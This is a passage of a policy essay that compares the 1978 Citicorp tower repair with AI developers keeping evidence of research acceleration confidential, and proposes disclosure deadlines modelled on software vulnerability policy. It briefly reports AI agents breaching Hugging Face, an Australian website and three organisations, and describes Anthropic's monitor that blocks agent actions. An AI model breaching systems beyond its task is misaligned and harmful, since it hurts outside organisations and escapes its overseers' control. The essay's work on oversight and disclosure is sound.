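Unlike the danger at Citicorp, which shrank as the repairs went on, AI acceleration can grow while the evidence is kept confidential. Anthropic's index rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so an intermediary that had agreed in February to say nothing until August would have stayed silent through the whole rise. Pachocki thinks many basic advances in training could come in quick succession "as soon as 2027". He points to mathematics, where a modest improvement in one of OpenAI's models was followed by a rapid series of answers to long-standing questions.

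If he is right, an intermediary can't assume that the next six months will resemble the last six. It could stay silent until researchers reach a milestone, such as better monitoring, but that might take years. A deadline would at least limit the delay, though the danger might not have passed by then.

### An independent checker

Robertson had teams of engineers and could examine the real building. The nearest recent equivalent was the outside review of the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI and eventually six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones has an interest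 in the matter because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the reviewers themselves acknowledged the agents' limitations.

The longer assignments should produce better work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. Embedded evaluators will also start earlier than many evaluators used to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Davenport's laboratory was in a similar position when it tested the tower a year before anyone proposed the bolts.

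METR has already shown that an outside checker can challenge a developer's account of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR warned that surveys like the one Anthropic relied on rarely produce well-calibrated answers. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The second point was useful because a company that watches only for full automation may not react to a large speed-up that comes first.

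METR published that criticism, so other researchers could judge it. Critics of OpenAI's perplexity figures objected within days, whereas NIST engineers published their challenge to LeMessurier's wind calculation 41 years after the repair. One careful evaluator working in confidence is better than none, but is a poor substitute for many critics with different assumptions when the measures are this new.

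### A public authority that knows the truth

New York's building officials learned the real reason for the welding and could have ordered the tower evacuated. No official has comparable powers over AI research in the United States. MINT Research reported in July that a draft Senate bill would let the federal government ask a court to block a model, but that objections from Anthropic and Senator Maria Cantwell had stalled it. Anthropic wanted disclosure requirements instead.

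The developers themselves say they shouldn't decide alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must settle the rules. *Research acceleration* adds that the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A developer that takes this view can hardly object in principle to an intermediary informing a government, though it may object to how much the intermediary discloses.

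Telling an authority about a danger may achieve little if its leaders don't accept that the danger exists. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary. Later that month his administration and several companies agreed on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which the companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't give the government the kind of power a building department has. Even a willing American government would have no authority over developers abroad.

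### Protection for people who don't know

The group in 1978 had a plan, however uncertain, to get people away from the tower. AI acceleration has no equivalent, because its possible harms aren't confined to one neighbourhood or one weekend, and no forecaster can give a day's notice of them.

Developers have safeguards that work without the public's knowledge. Raj reports that a monitor checks every action by Anthropic's research agents before they carry it out. The company examined more than a billion decisions from August and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious.

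Monitors like these are more useful than the strain gauges at Citicorp, because they can stop an action as well as record it. But they protect against particular mistakes by particular agents. If the pace of research is the danger, a company could block every harmful action its monitor recognises and still build systems that nobody understands well enough to control.

Defenders of secrecy could reply that a clerk who knew about the joints could have stayed home on a windy day, but most people who heard that AI research had sped up could do nothing to protect themselves that week. A warning might only frighten them. This is a fair objection to a vague public alarm, but some people could use the information. Legislators could write rules, companies could secure important computer systems, and researchers could change what they worked on. These preparations take months or years, and no evacuation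 could replace them, which is a reason to warn these people earlier.

### How quickly people heard in 2026

LeMessurier told the city about the danger 11 days after he began his calculations in Maine. The 2026 incidents show how long AI developers have taken to report problems, although most were security failures, not evidence of acceleration.

*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's account, gives the dates of the best-known breach and of the company's discovery that it was involved. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the admissions that followed. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure, and the Press Trust of India covers OpenAI's incident in September. The last three rows of the table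 give the dates of the acceleration figures.

| Case | When it happened | When those responsible knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citicorp's joints | Design and construction, 1970s | 28 July 1978 | City: 8 August 1978, after 11 days; public: May 1995, after nearly 17 years |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; detailed reports came out on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI knew |
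| OpenAI and the Australian website | Not stated | Not stated | After the Hugging Face breach became public |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September 2026 | Not stated | By 25 September, within five days |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April 2026 | Not stated | 30 July, three to four months after the first breach |
| OpenAI's research figures | January to mid-August 2026 | As it collected the data | 6 September, about three weeks after the latest data |
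| Anthropic's index | February to August 2026 | Not stated | 17 September, less than seven weeks after the latest data |
| OpenAI's perplexity scores | Faster progress during 2026 | Probably as it trained the models | 22 November, perhaps months later |

By this comparison, the public found out much sooner in 2026 than after 1978. The delays ranged from days to months, and the companies published real explanations instead of a cover story. In 1978, however, the city of New York found out about the danger faster than the public found out in most of the AI cases.

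The few incidents with known dates may also be a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI usually reports, because there may be many others. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim.

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, noticed it and announced it four days before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Faster research inside a company has no outside victim who might notice and complain, so outsiders may hear nothing about it until the developer chooses to publish or an evaluator insists on it.

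### Whether early publication would spur rivals

News of AI acceleration could make the danger worse, whereas news of Citicorp's weak joints would not have led anyone to build a weaker tower. A company that learns how much a rival has gained from automated research has a reason to automate faster, and investors might reward whichever company has the most alarming figures. An intermediary that published a sudden jump in one developer's index could start the race it wanted to prevent.

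Pachocki wrote that publishing perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. According to a Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, the head of Microsoft AI supported the effort and released a score of 0.819 for one of Microsoft's models, measured on the same test data. That put it close to the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Releasing the score helps establish a common measure, but it also lets Microsoft advertise how close it is to OpenAI, and it is too soon to know which effect will matter more.

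The risk of spurring rivals depends on what an intermediary publishes. A method for automating experiments could help a rival immediately, whereas a total such as 26 per cent only confirms that automation works, which every large developer already has good reason to believe. Rivals will learn less from a second such figure than from the first, and Anthropic plans to keep publishing its own figures. The risk is therefore a good reason to keep methods confidential, but a much weaker reason to hide how fast research is speeding up.

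## Terms for a time-limited quiet period

An intermediary could give a developer a few weeks to deal with a danger in private, as long as everyone agreed beforehand when the silence would end. Researchers who find flaws in other companies' software already work to deadlines like this. Deadlines for evidence of AI acceleration may need to be shorter, because the danger can grow while the intermediary waits. The terms should also forbid false statements and require a second expert whom the developer doesn't pay, notice to a government body at the start, a fallback plan to protect people outside the company, and publication afterwards.

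### Deadlines in software security

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the closest established practice to a quiet repair with an end date. A researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and publishes it after a fixed time. The maker can use that time to correct the code before attackers hear of the flaw.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that passes researchers' reports of software flaws to software makers, waits 45 days and then publishes the flaw whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows a different date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair means changing a technical standard. Makers can also negotiate the date to some extent.

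Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known deadline. Willis (2021) announced the team's "90+30" version, which gave users 30 days to install a patch before the team published the details. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw patched on day 47, which would become public on day 77. If the maker had no patch by day 90, the team normally published the details that day.

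That rule ended in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), Project Zero now publishes after 90 days in every ordinary case, and will cut the period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It attributes the change to AI, which helps attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a patch almost immediately.

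Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives a similar reason for shortening the deadlines on flaws the company finds in other people's software. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* gives an example of how quickly several people can now find the same flaw. When the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks.

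OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no disclosure deadline by default, though the company reserves the right to publish.

| Organisation | Time before publication | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Some negotiation |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, or 30 days after a patch | 14 days if a patch was nearly ready |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Rare exceptions for hardware |
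| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | 14 days if the maker is making progress |
| OpenAI, June 2025 policy | Open-ended | No limit |

### Announcing a flaw without describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it publicly announces a flaw about a week after reporting it to the maker. The announcement names the maker and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). Many makers build other companies' components into their own products, and the early notice lets them know to watch for a fix. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public list of these announcements, shows that the trial was still running on 3 November 2026.

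An intermediary could do something similar by announcing that it is reviewing a developer's data and giving the date it will report. Legislators and other researchers would then know when to expect a result, and the developer couldn't extend the quiet period without them noticing.

But the announcement might reveal more in AI than in software. Willis argues that all complex software has flaws, so one more is neither surprising nor alarming. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI, so news of a special review would suggest that the intermediary had found something. The intermediary could avoid this by reviewing every developer on a regular schedule and announcing every review, including the routine ones.

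### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Google Project Zero (2019), a list of questions and answers last updated in July 2025, argues for deadlines from the team's own experience. For more than a decade, the team's researchers had let makers decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. With deadlines, makers fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 flaws within the deadline or a short extension. One maker's response became 40 per cent faster over seven years.

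These are the team's own figures, and it had no comparison group. Makers might have become faster anyway as they took security more seriously.

The public list has more recent figures, with 57 fixes for flaws that the team reported in 2026 and a median time of 42 days. Only 19 of the fixes took 30 days or less, so the other two-thirds would have missed the 30-day deadline planned for 2028. Six more flaws were still unfixed after the 90-day deadline that Google's own employees had set, and five of those were in Google's Android software or Pixel phones.

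*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalysed records from 2001 to 2003 to compare flaws that were already public with flaws that only the maker knew about. In the raw data, makers took longer to patch the public flaws. After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger concluded that private reports led to patches 35 per cent later on average, but only about 13 per cent later for severe flaws.

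The blogger may have misread the result. This kind of model estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive figure for private reports would normally mean their patches came sooner. The model also fitted the data poorly, so it is weak evidence either way.

A press release carried by TMCnet (2020) describes a study of 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. The researchers found that publishing attack code before a patch existed did not make companies treat the problem as more urgent. That counts against the idea that exposure always speeds up repairs, but the study did not examine deadlines.

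Deadlines probably help, mostly with makers that can fix a flaw but keep putting it off. The lesson applies less well to AI acceleration, which has no known repair. A deadline supplies only one of the seven conditions that helped in 1978, the end date. It could still push a developer to decide on a pause or better monitoring, and it would make sure other people heard about the danger in time to prepare.

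### Comparing silence with a warning

A simple formula can compare the expected loss from silence with the cost of a warning. On expected loss alone, silence is better only if:

*p* × *f* × *L* < *C*

Here *p* is the chance of harm during the quiet period, *f* is the share of the loss that a warning would avert, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, and *C* is the cost of the warning.

For Citicorp, the earlier rough calculation put *p* at 0.8 per cent with the damper running in August. Suppose that a collapse would have killed 5,000 people and that a warning would have saved a fifth of them. The share is low because the group already had an evacuation plan, so a warning would mainly have saved people whom the plan failed to reach. Then:

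0.008 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 8 expected deaths

This is an average over many identical towers. In nearly all of them nobody would die, and in a few a warning would save about a thousand people. On these figures, silence was better only if a warning would have done more harm than eight deaths. Some people might have hurt themselves in a rush to leave, but a calm notice in early August seems unlikely to have caused eight deaths. Most of the cost would have been lost rent and business, and weighing those losses against lives requires putting a monetary value on a life.

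The expected number of deaths depends heavily on the assumptions. If the damper had been out all August, *p* would have been 2.3 per cent and the expected number of deaths 23. If instead LeMessurier had overestimated the danger tenfold, the expected number would have been less than one.

If the intermediary is going to publish anyway, *C* should include only the extra harm of speaking now instead of at the end of the quiet period, because silence only postpones the rest. At Citicorp that extra harm could have been large, because tenants would have had much less reason to leave once the welders had finished.

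The formula leaves out consent and honesty. A clerk in the tower might have refused to risk her life for the bank's sake even if silence produced the smallest total loss. The bank's "no danger" press release wronged everyone who relied on it, but it affects the formula's result only if it changes one of the four numbers.

The formula also doesn't show who bears each loss. In 1978 the bank would have borne much of *C*, while the people in and around the tower faced most of *L*. The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a warning might change it by slowing the repair or, with AI, by encouraging rivals to automate faster.

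Asking people to consent to a particular secret would reveal it, but they can consent to a general rule. A legislature could debate the terms of quiet periods before anyone had a finding to hide. This would be weaker consent than asking each person at risk, but stronger than any sought in 1978. The legislature could also set a maximum length for quiet periods, which NSPE's Case 98-9 didn't do.

### Why a growing danger needs a short deadline

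No one has measured how fast the risk from AI acceleration grows, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the monthly chance of serious harm starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every four months. The total risk is then about 0.36 per cent over three months and about 3.7 per cent over twelve, so a quiet period four times as long carries about ten times the risk.

The risks in the four quarters of that year are about 0.36, 0.61, 1.02 and 1.71 per cent. If the intermediary kept extending the silence by three months at a time, each extension would add about 1.7 times as much risk as the one before. Because the danger is growing, a safe quarter is poor evidence that the next one will be safe, though a developer might cite it as a reason to extend the silence.

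Each weld made the Citicorp building safer, but keeping evidence of AI acceleration confidential would become more dangerous over time unless the developer's safeguards improved faster than the danger grew.

Software disclosure deadlines are only a rough guide to how long a quiet period should last, because researchers set them partly by how long a patch takes to write. An intermediary would mainly need time to check its data and agree on precautions. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline seems a sensible starting point, with one extension of up to two weeks.

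### No false statements

During the quiet period, the developer, the intermediary and any officials involved could refuse to answer questions, but they couldn't deny the danger, invent another reason for the precautions, or mislead people with half-truths like Citicorp's remark about new wind data. The developer couldn't use the intermediary's involvement to reassure anyone, the way Citicorp used its engineers.

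They would have to give reporters the same refusal every time, even when they had nothing to hide. Otherwise reporters would soon learn that "no comment" meant a review had found something.

### A second expert whom the developer does not pay

Robertson's review was one of the best parts of the 1978 repair, but he also became the bank's adviser, and apparently nobody redid LeMessurier's estimate of how often a dangerous storm would come.

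The second expert on AI acceleration should therefore redo the main calculation from the raw records. All the developers could pay for the work through a shared fund, so that none of them could punish an unwelcome answer by cancelling the expert's contract. If the expert disagrees with the intermediary, they should also have the right to say so publicly when the quiet period ends.

### A government body told at the start

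If New York's officials had known of the danger before the bank issued its press release, they could have objected to it.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives a software maker 15 days to reply before the company turns to an outside coordinator. Evidence of AI acceleration should go to a government body on the same day it goes to the developer. The government body could then begin preparing for harm and ask other developers about similar dangers without revealing whose data had raised the concern.

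Officials can also make secrecy worse, as New York's acting building commissioner did when he repeated the bank's explanation. The government body should therefore be able to shorten the quiet period but not lengthen it. If its leaders dismissed the danger or wanted to avoid bad news, the intermediary would still publish on time.

### A written end date

The group in 1978 never agreed on when to tell the public. If they had set a date at the start, someone would have had to tell the public by then or justify waiting longer.

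The end date of the quiet period shouldn't depend on whether the danger has gone. According to Help Net Security, Project Zero often argued with vendors about whether they had fixed a flaw, so under its new policy the answer no longer affects when it publishes. AI developers and evaluators would find it even harder to agree on whether research had become safe.

Extensions are reasonable if they remain rare. Google Project Zero lists ten in 2,103 cases. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of flaws in processor chips, which stayed private for 216 days. An intermediary could allow its single extension only when the developer needed more time to finish a particular safeguard, and it should publish the reason later.

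### A fallback that protects people outside

The fallback in 1978 was an evacuation plan, but the surviving accounts include no agreed weather forecast that would have triggered it. An intermediary should write down in advance what would end the quiet period early. The list should include a leak, a serious accident, a further jump in the data, and a developer's refusal to keep sharing data.

Two software leaks in 2026 show why preparation matters. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw in the programming language Java that leaked in November. The research firm Calif announced that it was publishing early, and the makers released fixes that afternoon. In May, according to The Decoder, a researcher had agreed on a five-day silence with the groups that distribute the Linux operating system, but other people found and published the same type of flaw within hours, before any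 distributor had a patch ready.

The equivalent for AI acceleration would be a short public notice, written at the start and kept up to date. The developer would agree beforehand which training runs it would stop. During the quiet period, hospitals, banks and power companies could receive advice on protecting their computer systems without learning where the concern came from. These measures would protect people less directly than evacuating them from around a tower, but they would be better than starting to prepare on the day of a leak.

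### Publication afterwards

LeMessurier later said that he hadn't been ready to tell the whole story in 1978. Under an automatic rule, publication wouldn't have to wait until somebody felt ready. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces such a rule for flaws that outsiders find in the company's products. If a report submitted from December 2026 onward earns a reward of $10,000 or more, Google will normally publish it at least 30 days after the fix.

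An intermediary should publish its estimate, the uncertainty, the precautions the developer took and any disagreement from the second expert. It should also publish what everyone involved told the public during the quiet period, so readers can check whether they kept to the terms. It could leave out the research methods that would help a rival.

### An invented case from first data to publication

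Suppose a developer sends an intermediary its research records every month. Under their agreement, signed a year earlier, a quiet period begins if the estimated speed-up from AI doubles within six months. The agreement also requires the intermediary to publish at once if a checked estimate reaches three times the normal speed.

On 1 March the intermediary estimates that AI made the company's research three times as fast in February, up from 1.5 times in November. Nobody has checked the estimate yet, so the quiet period begins. The intermediary informs the company and a government body that day, and tells both that the period will end on 15 April, 45 days later.

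By 12 March the second expert has gone through the raw records. The company had installed many new processors in January, and the intermediary hadn't fully allowed for them. The expert's estimate is 2.2, with a likely range from 1.8 to 2.7. The speed-up hasn't clearly doubled, but it has risen by almost half in three months. Under the agreement, no one can cancel publication just because a finding has become less dramatic, so the end date stays the same.

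The company agrees to have people review every change that AI agents make to its training software, and it postpones its next large training run until the reviewers catch up. When a reporter asks whether the intermediary has found a problem, the company gives its usual answer, that it never discusses a review before the report comes out.

Early in April the new data put the speed-up at 2.4. The danger appears to be growing despite the precautions, but the figure is below the limit for immediate publication. The company asks for six more weeks to understand the increase. The intermediary refuses because the company has no specific safeguard to finish, and the terms wouldn't allow six weeks anyway.

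On 15 April the intermediary publishes the estimate of 2.4, the mistaken first figure and the company's precautions. The second expert adds that the human reviewers are falling behind and that the company should postpone further training runs. Rival companies learn how fast the research is going but not how to copy it. Legislators can ask all the developers whether the same thing is happening to them.

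If an employee had leaked the original figure of three on 25 March, the fallback would have started that day. The intermediary could have published the corrected estimate and explained the error within hours because the expert had already checked the data. If the intermediary had waited for a leak before arranging that check, people might have spent weeks arguing about the wrong number.

### Objections

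Developers might stop sharing their data if they knew it would become public. Project Zero has less reason to worry about this because it can test software without the maker's help. An intermediary needs records that only the developer has, so a strict disclosure deadline could leave it without the evidence.

The developer and the intermediary could reduce this risk by agreeing on the terms before the first data arrive, since the developer would then know what the intermediary could publish. The intermediary could also keep a public list of the companies taking part, so people would notice if one withdrew. Anthropic, which plans to give other companies 30 days to fix serious flaws, would find it awkward to demand unlimited secrecy for its own figures.

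Some developers might leave anyway, and only a law could make them share their records. But an intermediary that accepted permanent secrecy in exchange for data would be in the same position Davenport would have been in if LeMessurier had said nothing.

A deadline might also force the intermediary to publish an ambiguous finding. Project Zero expects its reports to be good enough for a maker to reproduce the flaw, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure AI acceleration. A frightening but mistaken estimate could damage a company or lead to a bad law before anyone found the error. After several false alarms, people might ignore a real warning.

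These are good reasons to publish the range and the disagreement along with the estimate. The intermediary could also report that the data don't yet support a conclusion. Withholding all unclear results would be worse, because outsiders can often help clarify them, as the NIST engineers eventually did with LeMessurier's wind calculation.

Short deadlines can also distort priorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that makers warned Project Zero they might have to fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones, and that some makers might stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers will "burn out and give up".

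An AI developer under similar pressure might focus on making its figures look better, for example by recording work done by AI agents as human work. An expert with the raw records could catch some of this, and using several measures would make the figures harder to manipulate. But if the developer's staff spent the 45 days improving the figures instead of the safeguards, the quiet period would delay a warning without making anyone safer.
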